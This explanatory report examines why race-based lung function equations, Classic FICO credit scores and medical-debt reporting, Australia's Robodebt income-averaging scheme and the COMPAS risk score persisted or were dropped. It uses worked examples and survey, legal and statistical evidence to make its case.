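The Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, published separate equations in 2012 for white, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people, with an average for everyone else. The data came from 74,187 people in 33 countries who had never smoked and had no respiratory symptoms. For the 2022 equation, GLI Global, the researchers used the same data but dropped race as a predictor and weighted the four groups equally. The result is in effect a weighted average of the group equations. As *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains, "race neutral" means only that a laboratory no longer uses race to choose the equation. The prediction still depends on the mix of groups in the data.

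Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues (2023), in *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, applied the old and new equations to tests from 8,431 patients at one academic medical centre. With the new equations, the share of Black patients with a restrictive pattern, meaning that the lungs hold less air than expected, rose from 26.8% to 37.5%. Among white patients it fell from 22.6% to 18.0%. Obstruction, in which air leaves too slowly, hardly changed in either group, because doctors diagnose it from the ratio of FEV1 to FVC and the predictions for the two volumes shift together. The diagnosis or severity grade changed for 30% of Black patients and 24% of white patients.

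### No true value to check against

Researchers can check a kidney equation against measured filtration, but they can't check a lung equation this way. The spirometer measures the lungs directly, and the equation predicts how a sick person would breathe without the disease, which nobody can observe. Developers have traditionally tested their equations on healthy volunteers, which favours race-specific equations. If Black volunteers blow out less air on average, an equation that predicts less for them will fit better, whether the shortfall is innate or comes from polluted air and dangerous jobs.

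Researchers have therefore looked at what happens to patients later. Burney and Hooper found in 2012 that a given FVC carried the same risk of death for Black and white people. In a later study of national survey data, Black participants no longer had a higher death rate after researchers adjusted for how much air each person could blow out. If a small volume is equally dangerous in both groups, calling it normal in one hides a risk. Studies like these made up much of the evidence the ATS cited for its decision.

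However, they are weaker evidence than they look. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested three equations on people who had smoked or had respiratory symptoms or disease. For predicting death within ten years, the race-specific equation had an AUC of 0.604 and GLI Global had 0.640. A deliberately bad equation that predicted the same FEV1 for every adult, regardless of age, sex or height, had 0.787. This is probably because older people tend to have lower FEV1 and are more likely to die, so a score that isn't adjusted for age partly reflects age. Part of GLI Global's smaller advantage over the race-specific equation could arise in the same way, since Black Americans die younger on average for many reasons besides lung disease.

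Another way to test the new equation, GLI Global, is to check whether the patients it reclassifies later lose lung function faster. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 24,662 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, 988 of them Black. GLI Global changed the FEV1 reading of 110 Black patients from normal to abnormal. Their FEV1 fell by 2.06% a year, compared with 1.59% for Black patients whose reading stayed normal and 1.89% for those whose reading was abnormal on both equations. This is the pattern to expect if the new equation is finding real disease, but the differences were not statistically significant. For FVC, the reclassified patients declined at about the same rate as the normal group.

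An editorial a year later described this result more confidently. Vyas and Levy (2026), in *From Recommendation to Reality*, call the evidence "reassuring" and write that reclassified Black patients show accelerated decline. With 110 patients and such wide margins of error, that is too strong. (Vyas co-wrote *Hidden in Plain Sight*, and both belong to an ATS group on equity in lung testing.)

The weighting also builds in an assumption. The race-neutral prediction lies 60% of the way from the Black standard to the white one in the invented example, and Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that it lies about 62% of the way for real Black adults. Using GLI Global therefore amounts to assuming that harmful surroundings cause 62% of the gap in FEV1 and that the rest would exist anyway. Nobody estimated this figure, which results from counting four groups equally. An earlier analysis by the two researchers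 and others attributed only 26.3% of the gap to social factors. With that figure, the man in the example would have a predicted FEV1 of 3.63 litres and a result of 79.9%, almost exactly on the line. The true share may well be higher, because surveys miss many things that damage lungs, but nobody knows by how much.

### Who has switched

*Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, February 2026) is the most detailed survey on the uptake of race-neutral equations. Of the 231 lung specialists who were sent questionnaires, 66 (29%) replied. Of the 63 who answered the question about which equation their laboratory used, 34 (54%) said it was already race-neutral, 30% said it was race-specific, and 16% did not know.

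The survey ran from February to May 2024, so it describes the situation a year after the recommendation rather than in 2026. Almost all the respondents (95%) worked in academic medicine, where doctors tend to hear about new guidance early, so the true national rate was probably lower. Although 64% of respondents recommended race-neutral equations, only about half correctly answered both questions about how the choice of equation affects Black and white patients' results.

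Brems and colleagues also cite a survey of 47 heads of lung divisions, which found that 66% of institutions had switched six months after the recommendation. Six months after the kidney recommendation, only 30% of laboratories had adopted the new equation. The two surveys covered different kinds of institution, but nothing in them suggests that teaching hospitals were slower to change their lung equation. Most of the extra delay came before the 2023 decision, and some of the rest comes from health systems that considered the recommendation and held back.

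### Why Veterans Affairs stopped

Some VA hospitals switched to race-neutral norms early. In *The Time for Race-Neutral Pulmonary Function Norms is Now*, Sporn, Conner and colleagues (2024) report that their Chicago hospital switched in August 2022, eight months before the ATS recommendation, and that six of the eight facilities in its regional network had done so by the time they wrote. They urged the national office to follow. In *Reply to* (List, Au and colleagues, 2024), VA officials answered that about 30% of facilities had switched and said they had asked the rest to wait.

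The officials wrote most about lung cancer surgery. Surgeons check lung function before removing part of a lung because the patient will have to breathe with what is left. Horsfall and colleagues describe a study that gave American surgeons hypothetical cases and suggested that race-neutral readings could cut referrals of Black patients for surgery from 79% to 53%. The VA had eliminated racial differences in lung cancer treatment and deaths among its patients. Its internal data suggested that the new equation might lead doctors to consider Black and Asian veterans for surgery less often.

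Changing the equation does not change a patient's lungs, so a drop like this would come from surgeons applying familiar cut-offs to percentages that now mean something different. Some of the lost operations might have cured people and others might have been too dangerous to attempt, but the vignettes cannot show how many of each because the patients were imaginary.

The other concern was disability pay. A projection published in May 2024 estimated that the race-neutral equation would raise annual payments to Black veterans by $1.10 billion, or 17%, and reduce payments to white veterans by $0.52 billion, or about 1%. Payments would change for 413,000 veterans in all. The changes amount to less than 2% of the VA's disability spending, but the gains and losses would fall along racial lines, and the officials warned that this could raise constitutional problems over equal protection.

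It is unclear how much the projection contributed to the pause. Vyas and Levy name it and the surgery study as the two causes. But the VA put the lung equation under review in 2023, before the projection appeared. Vyas and Levy also cite a July 2024 STAT report that the department disputed the claim that payments would change greatly. Officials said they wanted evidence about what happens to patients, which the ATS had not supplied.

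Critics of the pause accept that both effects could occur but think they call for different remedies. Sporn and colleagues want better ways to assess surgical risk and disability, with less reliance on spirometry. Vyas and Levy argue that a fall in surgery would show that nobody had properly explained the new numbers to surgeons. They call the shift in payments an "overdue recalibration" and point out that waiting also harms Black patients, because race-specific equations delay their diagnosis. Khazanchi and colleagues suggest accepting the old equations for a limited period, so that people don't suddenly lose money. These are good reasons not to keep the old equations indefinitely, but they are less convincing as reasons to switch at once, because surgeons would need retraining first.

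### One number with conflicting uses

Lung results also affect more decisions outside medicine than kidney results do. Most US states use some edition of the AMA guide in workers' compensation cases, and some state laws still require an outdated one. Khazanchi and colleagues found that federal rules on workplace safety, veterans' benefits and miners' health required race-based equations in certain programmes. Three of these researchers helped persuade the guide's editorial panel to adopt the race-neutral standard in July 2024, but a year later the published guide still did not include the change. A hospital that has switched to the race-neutral equation can therefore still need the old one for some patients' paperwork.

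These uses also conflict. In 1978, federal cotton-dust rules required a race adjustment to stop employers from rejecting Black applicants based on lung tests. That concern remains. According to the May 2024 projection, the race-neutral equation would make 754,000 more Black adults ineligible for firefighting jobs, although few would ever apply for one.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi connect this conflict to a mathematical result about fairness. Race-specific scoring gives Black and white people the same average score, which protects Black applicants when an employer sets a cut-off. Race-neutral scoring makes a given score carry roughly the same risk for everyone, which doctors need. One score cannot do both as long as average lung volumes differ between the groups and risk depends on volume. Clinics could use one equation and employers another when screening applicants, but the ATS recommended GLI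 Global for everyone and called for a wider rethink of how employers and insurers use the tests.

### Calculators that were easier to change

Race was easier to remove from two other tools. The VBAC calculator estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. PREVENT, from the American Heart Association, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease and replaces an older calculator that used race. According to DiMe, a digital medicine society, doctors usually open the VBAC calculator on a website, and it is not normally part of the hospital's records system. Whoever runs the site can change the formula for everybody with one update.

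Another advantage of these calculators, besides being online, is that they predict events researchers can count, such as a birth or a heart attack, so researchers can check the predictions against what happened. But putting a calculator online doesn't mean that doctors will use it. Although PREVENT was available by early 2024, a young doctor writing in *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (Undark, 2026) describes its use as the exception until March 2026, when it became the rule.

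*The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the health policy research group KFF, describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools. Vyas and Levy count at least eight algorithms revised since 2020. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite a count of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity, so the revised ones are probably still a minority, though the two counts may not cover the same tools. Two medical societies have refused to remove race from their calculators, one for chest surgery and one for fractures caused by osteoporosis. They concluded that the resulting loss of accuracy would unfairly affect the underserved groups the change was meant to help.

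## Why do lenders keep old credit scores and disputed variables?

A lender that misjudges its applicants loses money, either on loans that go bad or on good customers it turns away. Even so, American mortgage lenders have been slower to replace an outdated score than hospitals have been to replace an outdated equation. For about two decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders nationwide, required the same old versions of the FICO credit score. They first accepted an alternative in April 2026. Credit scores also generally counted unpaid medical bills against people as heavily as other unpaid bills, although researchers at the US consumer bureau reported in 2014 that this exaggerated the risk.

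### From a credit record to a decision

A scorecard gives points for each attribute of a person's credit record and adds them up. Developers take old records, check which borrowers later fell behind, and set the points so that higher totals go with better odds, meaning more borrowers who repay for each one who defaults. The lender then picks a cut-off score. Here is an invented scorecard for a woman who wants a mortgage.

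| Attribute | Her record | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | one | 170 |
| Share of credit card limits in use | 45% | 130 |
| Age of oldest account | six years | 150 |
| Applications for credit in the past year | two | 90 |
| Debts with a collection agency | none | 100 |
| Total | | 640 |

On this scorecard 600 points mean odds of 20 to 1, and every further 40 points double the odds:

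score = 600 + 40 × log₂(odds ÷ 20)

Her 640 points therefore mean repayment odds of 40 to 1, or a default rate of 1 in 41 (2.4%). The cut-off is 620, so she gets the mortgage.

Suppose a hospital passes one of her unpaid bills to a debt collection agency, which reports it to the credit bureaus, the companies that keep people's credit records. Lenders call such an entry a collection. One collection cuts her points in the last row from 100 to 60. Her total drops to 600, her estimated default rate doubles to about 1 in 21 (4.8%), and the lender refuses her. If a medical bill deserves a deduction of only 15 points, her score should have been 625 and the refusal was a mistake. The lender will probably never find out, because it has no repayment record for a loan it did not make.

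Credit scores run from 300 to 850. *Data point* (Brevoort and Kambara, 2014) uses a published estimate that a collection takes about 115 points off a score of 780. FICO (2018) explained in a letter to the mortgage regulator that its scores rank borrowers by risk, and that the default rate at a given score changes with the economy and lending practices.

### The slow retirement of Classic FICO

Classic FICO, the score that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required, has three versions, one for each national credit bureau: FICO 5 at Equifax, FICO 4 at TransUnion and FICO 2 at Experian. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates the two companies, began considering a replacement in 2014. By December 2017, Classic FICO had been the standard for more than 12 years. That month, FHFA asked the industry about two candidates, FICO 9 and VantageScore 3.0, in its *Credit Score Request for Input*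 (2017). VantageScore comes from a company that the three credit bureaus own together.

Kaul and Goodman (2018), of the Urban Institute, a research group in Washington, called the existing model outdated and thought the candidates to replace it did not go far enough. Both candidates could count rent and phone payments, but credit bureaus have very little of this information, and most of it concerns people who have fallen behind, so a tenant who always paid on time would still not get a higher score for it.

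Congress then intervened, which probably slowed the change. In its March 2018 letter, FICO had warned that a bill on credit scores could delay the review. The bill became law that year, and in July FHFA stopped the review to work on the formal process for validating scores that the law required. The law listed what the process had to consider, including a score's accuracy and its record of predicting default, but did not require anyone to adopt a new score. FHFA (2019) set out these criteria in the resulting regulation, and developers could apply from 2020. In October 2022, FHFA (2022) approved two newer models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, and described both as more accurate than Classic FICO. Even if the first critique came no earlier than 2014, the decision took eight years.

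The changeover has been slow too. FHFA planned to require both new scores on every loan, although the industry had told it that a single replacement would be simpler and quicker. It first aimed for early 2024 but, according to HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast*, moved the target to late 2025 because of concerns from the industry and members of Congress. In January 2025 FHFA withdrew that date without setting another, and in July it announced that lenders could instead choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0. MBA Newslink's *FHFA, HUD Announce Next Steps for VantageScore 4.0, FICO 10T Adoption* reports that the first stage, announced in April 2026, covered 21 lenders. All approved lenders got the choice on 9 September 2026, according to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026).

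FICO 10T is not yet in general use. *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026) reports that the regulator announced its schedule on 24 November 2026. It plans a pilot in December 2027, a limited rollout in April 2028 and general use in September 2028, when Classic FICO will retire. If these target dates hold, the replacement will have taken about six years. By comparison, two-thirds of American laboratories had adopted the race-free kidney equation within about two years of the recommendation.

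New score versions keep appearing in the meantime. In 2017, FHFA left VantageScore 4.0 out of its review partly because adding it could delay the decision. VantageScore released version 5.0 in July 2026, while lenders were still adopting 4.0 (Finkelstein 2026, *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*).

### Who has to change at once

Beth Israel could drop the kidney multiplier without asking other hospitals, but a mortgage lender that preferred a newer credit score could not switch on its own, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would not have bought its loans. The two companies had to consider everyone who relies on the score after the sale, and FHFA's 2017 document describes these parties.

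| Party | What it uses the score for | What it would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | Deciding who qualifies and at what price | Lending policies and software |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Minimum scores, fees, reports to investors | All of these systems, over 12 to 18 months |
| Credit report resellers | Merging the three bureaus' reports into one | Software that sends the reports on |
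| Mortgage insurers | Setting premiums | Pricing models, and rate filings with each state's regulator |
| Bond investors | Predicting defaults and early repayment | Their models, and the prices they will pay |

Bond investors are the hardest to accommodate. Many agree to buy a bundle of mortgages before they know which loans it will contain, which they can do because the bundles are so alike. The Progressive Policy Institute (2017) argued that accepting VantageScore would threaten this standardisation for little benefit.

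These costs explain only part of the delay. In 2017 the industry estimated that switching would take at least 12 to 24 months, but 47 months passed between the approval in October 2022 and general access to VantageScore 4.0. Some of the extra time went into providing data that investors wanted, showing how the new scores would have rated old loans with known outcomes. In 2018 Kaul and Goodman had suggested publishing this data. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released it for VantageScore 4.0 in July 2024 but for FICO 10T only in July 2026, after FICO reached an agreement with FHFA in December 2025.

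### Why the tests favoured the old score

Before asking for comments in 2017, FHFA had Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac compare Classic FICO with the two candidates. It concluded that a change would bring "only marginal benefits", mainly because both companies run automated systems that also consider an applicant's income, savings and full credit record, and these systems predicted default better than any of the three scores alone. Fannie Mae's system did not use the score to estimate risk. It only checked that the applicant had at least 620, the minimum at the time, and Kaul and Goodman therefore describe the score as "mainly a gateway". A more accurate score could hardly improve the systems' predictions. But the score still excluded an applicant with 610, and it helped determine the fees for those who met the minimum.

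The accuracy comparison also used only loans that the two companies had already bought. It excluded applicants whom Classic FICO had kept out, so it could not show how many of them would have repaid. FHFA ran a separate simulation to see whether more loans would qualify under the newer scores. Its director, Melvin Watt, told Congress in October 2017 that the differences in access were not significant.

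Even if the test had covered everyone, a measure of ranking such as the AUC changes very little when a score misjudges a small group. Suppose 5% of borrowers, defaulters and repayers alike, have scores that are 20 points too low. The AUC compares every defaulter with every repayer, and just under 10% of those pairs include a misjudged borrower. Correcting the scores changes the order of a pair only if the misjudged borrower was less than 20 points behind the other one. If that is true of one such pair in ten, about 1% of all pairs change order. Some of those changes make the ranking worse, because the borrower who moves up is the one who defaults, so the AUC improves by less than 0.01. A lender looking at that number would see little reason to rebuild its systems, even though the correction would turn a refusal into a mortgage for misjudged borrowers just below the cut-off.

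FICO, which sells the score, claims that lenders using FICO 10T could approve 5% more mortgages than with the current score without taking on more risk. FICO has an incentive to choose a flattering comparison, but it at least reports the gain in approvals, which matter to both lenders and applicants.

Lenders who sell their loans have another reason not to worry about accuracy, because they usually pass the default risk to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. FICO made this point in 2018 when it argued against letting lenders choose between scores. It warned that they would favour whichever score covered the most people, including those whose credit records FICO considered too thin to score reliably.

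### Comparability, and what happened when lenders could choose

FICO's strongest argument for staying with its own scores was that lenders could update the formula without changing every cut-off and price. It designs each version so that the same score represents the same risk. A 620 on FICO 9, for example, should carry the same risk as a 620 on Classic FICO. VantageScore also runs from 300 to 850, but its 620 represents a different level of risk.

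Kaul and Goodman thought investors would soon learn to treat a 700 on Classic FICO and a 705 on VantageScore alike if loans with those scores defaulted equally often. This works for a bundle of loans but is less help with individual borrowers, because the models rank people differently and no fixed adjustment turns one score into the other. FICO cited a finding by the consumer bureau that 27% of consumers had "economically meaningful" differences between the two brands of score, even after adjustment.

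The lenders' associations were mostly worried about having two brands of credit score. The American Bankers Association preferred a single new score as the cheapest option, according to Mortgage Underwriter's *FHFA Receives Industry Feedback on Credit Score RFI*. The community bankers' association wanted FICO 9, because moving to an entirely different score would be disproportionately expensive for small banks. This was an argument against VantageScore rather than for keeping Classic FICO, which stayed because there was no agreement on a successor.

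FHFA had also seen a danger that lenders allowed to submit the higher score would tend to submit the one that erred in the borrower's favour, leaving Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with more risk than they charged for. As safeguards, in 2017 it proposed separate price lists for the two scores and a rule that lenders commit to one score for a period such as a year. The 2026 arrangement includes neither. Lenders choose loan by loan, and since 30 September the fees for both scores have followed the same price list. FHFA's *VantageScore 4.0 Implementation FAQ* promises "appropriate risk mitigants" but doesn't name them.

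A borrower's FICO score and VantageScore can differ widely. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a big lender, told a trade magazine about borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a difference worth thousands of dollars in fees (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). A loan originator quoted in the same article says people with long credit histories, like her, tend to do worse on VantageScore.

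VantageScore's share of newly securitised mortgages rose from 5% in September 2026 to more than 20% in October, according to company figures in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026). This is evidence against the idea that lenders kept Classic FICO mainly out of habit. Many switched within weeks once they had permission and a financial reason, though some had been preparing since at least April. However, in *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026), a 44-year veteran of the industry predicts that the new score will take a long time to become standard. The rapid uptake is also weak evidence of VantageScore's accuracy, since a lender that only wanted higher scores would have switched too.

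### Medical bills as a warning sign

Medical debt was on one in five American credit records in 2013 and accounted for 45% of the debts that collection agencies had reported, according to Brevoort (2013), in *Medical Debt in Credit Scoring Models*. Policymakers had already considered banning it from credit scores. People rarely choose to fall ill, and they often can't find out the price of treatment beforehand. Some do not know that a bill exists, or believe that their insurer has paid it. Half of the debts were for less than $207, as CFPB's *Here's how medical debt hurts your credit report* notes. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for which Brevoort worked.)

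Medical debt may still be a useful predictor, since someone with an unpaid hospital bill may well be short of money. Brevoort and Kambara tested this using a panel of about five million anonymous credit records. They took people's scores in September 2011 and checked who fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next two years. Many people with medical collections also had other kinds, so they compared people with mostly medical collections to people with mostly non-medical ones.

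Among people who scored 620 and had mostly medical collections, 12.8% fell behind on a newly opened account. That was the rate for people who scored 625 in the whole population, so the model had scored the first group 5 points too low. Among people who scored 620 and had mostly non-medical collections, the rate was 16.2%, the same as for people who scored 610, so their scores were 10 points too high. Across all scores, people with mostly medical collections performed like people who scored about 10 points higher. *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Richard Cordray on the Medical Debt Study* gives a larger median gap, 16 to 22 points, for people who had paid off most of their medical collections. Many scoring models did not raise people's scores for paying off collections.

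This was in effect a calibration check on one group, and it found an error that a ranking test would have missed. In the same data, delinquency fell steadily as scores rose, so the score ranked borrowers properly overall. The CFPB estimated that even a gap of 10 to 20 points could eventually cost a borrower near the cutoff for a worse loan category tens of thousands of dollars on a mortgage.

The bureau later claimed more than the study had shown. When it proposed a ban, it argued that medical debts have "little to no predictive value", according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Medical Debt* (2025). Brevoort and Kambara had shown that a medical collection should lower a score less than other collections do, which is a reason to change its weight but not necessarily to remove it. Their study also covered only one two-year period. The American Bankers Association objected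 that the result came mainly from people who had paid most of their medical bills, and that those with mostly unpaid bills looked similar to people without medical debt.

Better evidence for the bureau's view came later. *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports* (Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) found that even medical debts of $500 or more do not meaningfully predict default. It also concluded that deleting these debts is unlikely to affect people's access to credit. If these findings are right, lenders would lose little by giving up the information, but borrowers would also gain less than campaigners hoped.

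### Deleting the data instead of changing the score

Developers responded to the criticism fairly soon. When the 2014 study came out, VantageScore 3.0 already ignored paid collections. FICO 9 ignored them too, and gave less weight to unpaid medical collections. But these improvements could not help borrowers whose lenders planned to sell the mortgage to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, because those lenders had to use Classic FICO.

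The first change to reach mortgage applicants was in their credit reports. According to insideARM's *CFPB Publishes Data Point on Positive Impacts of Removing Medical Debt Tradelines*, the three credit bureaus announced in March 2022 that they would stop listing some medical debts. In July 2022 they removed paid medical collections and began waiting a year, instead of six months, before listing new ones. In April 2023 they removed collections under $500. The CFPB expected about half of the people with medical debt on their reports to have none left. Debts missing from a report can't lower a score, so the change worked even for Classic FICO. Although nobody had to reprogram a lender's systems or reprice a bond, the change came eight years after the study.

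In January 2025 the consumer bureau tried to go further by issuing a rule that would have removed all medical debt from credit reports and barred lenders from using it in their decisions. The bureau estimated that the rule would erase $49 billion in bills from the records of 15 million people, who would still owe the money, and raise their scores by 20 points on average.

FICO had argued that removing every medical debt could make scores less predictive. This is more plausible for the debts that remained on credit reports than for the small, recent or paid bills already removed, which are most likely to reflect a billing dispute or a slow insurer. An old unpaid bill for several thousand dollars might tell a lender something about a borrower that it can't learn elsewhere, although the findings of Duarte and colleagues are evidence against this. A trade group for debt collectors also objected,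 predicting that medical providers would lose $24 billion in the first year because fewer patients would pay. Critics also expected more lawsuits against patients and higher charges up front.

The rule never took effect. A credit union league and the credit bureaus' trade association sued in Texas, arguing that the consumer bureau had exceeded its legal powers. After the change of government in January 2025, the consumer bureau itself asked the court to put the rule on hold, and the court struck it down that July. The credit bureaus' own removals did not depend on the rule, but an unpaid medical bill of $500 or more can still appear on a credit report after a year unless state law forbids it. Mortgage lenders can keep using Classic FICO until at least September 2028.

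## Why do public agencies keep disputed scores and automated rules, and what made some stop?

A lender that scores applicants badly can lose customers to a rival, but a benefits office or probation service has no rivals, so pressure to change has to come from courts, journalists, inspectors or the agency's own lawyers. In Australia, the agency's lawyers objected to the automated debt scheme later known as Robodebt before it was in use, but the government started it in 2015, and it kept producing false debts until November 2019.

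### How averaging created debts

Australians on income support had to report their earnings each fortnight, and their payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, wanted to find people who had reported too little. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department took a person's annual earnings from the tax office, divided them by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain, and it demanded repayment if they couldn't disprove the difference.

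Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the tax year, loses her job and goes on benefits for the second half.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 each | nothing |
| What she reported | not on benefits | nothing |
| What averaging assumed | $1,000 each | $1,000 each |

Suppose, using invented rates, that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100. Her true earnings entitle her to the full $600. The averaged earnings would entitle her to $600 − 0.5 × $900 = $150. The department concludes that it overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights and sends her a bill for $5,850, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

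The calculation is reliable only for people whose earnings hardly vary, and many people on benefits have irregular work. It looks reasonable because the annual total is right. Students were especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out. The scheme also went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a job they had left years earlier.

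Staff had occasionally used averaging before Robodebt, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that their income had been regular. Two officials who developed the scheme later defended it by saying that averaging had "always been used". But the earlier practice included a check that the person's income had been regular, while Robodebt left it to the person receiving the letter to show that it had not.

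### Warnings that went nowhere

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) traces the idea to a June 2014 Human Services memo, which wrongly stated that legislation was no obstacle. Lawyers at Social Services, the separate department responsible for the policy and the law, advised that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* dates this advice to November 2014.

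Human Services also had its own evidence before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% of them differed. The comparison showed that averaging produced errors, though not how large they were.

In January 2015, after Social Services repeated its objections, an official at Human Services removed the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from a draft brief for the minister, along with the statement that the law would have to change. The plan stayed the same. In March a Cabinet committee approved a proposal that promised no change to how the department assessed income. The royal commission described officials under intense pressure to find savings, who felt they had to "just get it done".

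Two officials also intentionally misled other agencies, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigated six people referred by the royal commission. It found that in 2015 a general manager at Human Services had misled officers of Social Services, and that in 2017 a deputy secretary at Social Services had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct.

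The second deception mattered a great deal. By the end of 2016 people were complaining publicly that the debts were wrong and possibly unlawful, and in January 2017 Human Services paused the scheme to fix some of its problems. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. The royal commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt at the start of 2017, when it had become apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. Instead ministers attacked the critics in the media. The government also hired the consultancy PwC to help with the scheme's problems but never took receipt of PwC's critical report.

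Meanwhile the department was losing cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could dispute their debts. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. A minister quoted in that document counts at least 424 cases in which the tribunal found fault with averaging.

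The department did not appeal Carney's rulings. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that this suited the department because the tribunal's first-tier decisions were not public, and an appeal to the second tier would have made them public. By accepting each loss, the department dealt with one person's debt and kept the rule for everyone else. People who got letters later had no way of knowing that a tribunal had already rejected the method.

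Some of this was probably neglect rather than strategy. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch told the royal commission she had read neither a key ruling nor the 2014 legal advice. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is a reasonable point, but somebody still had to pick out the rulings that challenged the method itself. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for identifying such rulings and for publishing first-tier decisions with wider legal significance.

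### How Robodebt ended

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser, told the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income, and late that year the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. Carney had reached the same conclusion two and a half years earlier. The difference seems to be that a public Federal Court judgment would apply to everybody, and the department couldn't limit its effect by cancelling one debt.

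In 2020 the government settled a class action, cancelled all debts based even partly on averaging, and promised to repay the money it had collected. The New Daily reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and that several people took their own lives while it was pursuing them for false debts.

The decision to stop came about three years after the public criticism of late 2016 and about five years after the internal legal advice. Stopping was then fairly quick because the department could stop sending letters without a new formula, so path dependence explains little of the delay. Weak validation also explains less than one might expect, since people inside the government knew about both the legal and the arithmetical flaw before the scheme began. The promised savings better explain why the scheme started than why it lasted. The online system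 worked so badly that the department had to take on many temporary staff, and it became apparent that the savings would never reach the forecast.

### COMPAS and the two meanings of fair

Officials hid the evidence against Robodebt. The evidence on COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, has been public for a decade, but people still disagree about what it means.

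*Machine Bias* (2016), by journalists at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether the police arrested them again within two years. A new arrest is only a proxy for a new crime. The errors tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 44.9% of Black people and 23.5% of white people had a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, 28.0% of Black people and 47.7% of white people had a low score.

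Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so a judge could interpret such a score much the same way for either group.

Both sets of figures are right, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and police will arrest 50 people in group A again and 30 in group B. In both groups, the score labels as "high risk" 60% of the people who will be arrested again, and 60% of the people with that label are arrested again.

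| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 50 | 30 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 30 | 18 |
| Labelled high risk but not arrested | 20 | 12 |
| Not arrested again | 50 | 70 |
| False-alarm rate | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% | 12 ÷ 70 = 17% |

The score passes Northpointe's test of fairness because people with the label have a 60% chance of arrest in either group. It fails ProPublica's test because, among people who stay out of trouble, those in group A are more than twice as likely to get the label as those in the other group.

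Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), showed that this is not a peculiarity of COMPAS. Let p be the share of a group arrested again, v the share of people with the label who are arrested, and s the share of those arrested who had the label. Then:

false-alarm rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × s

For group A this gives 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 40%, and for group B 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 17%. If v and s are the same in both groups, the false-alarm rates must differ unless the groups have the same arrest rate p or the label is never wrong. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a similar result at about the same time.

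COMPAS therefore cannot satisfy both tests as long as arrest rates differ between the groups. An agency that wants to keep the score can cite the test it passes while critics cite the one it fails, and more data will not resolve the dispute. One could still decide that false alarms matter more when the result may be prison, but that is a value judgement that no court or legislature has settled for the whole country.

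Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen his COMPAS scores, argued before Wisconsin's Supreme Court that he couldn't challenge them because the company kept its formula secret. In July 2016, two months after ProPublica's article, the court ruled that judges could keep using COMPAS, provided that it was not the deciding factor and that the scores came with written warnings about their limits. The court acknowledged the criticism by requiring warnings but still let judges see the scores, which is a typical way for a disputed tool to survive.

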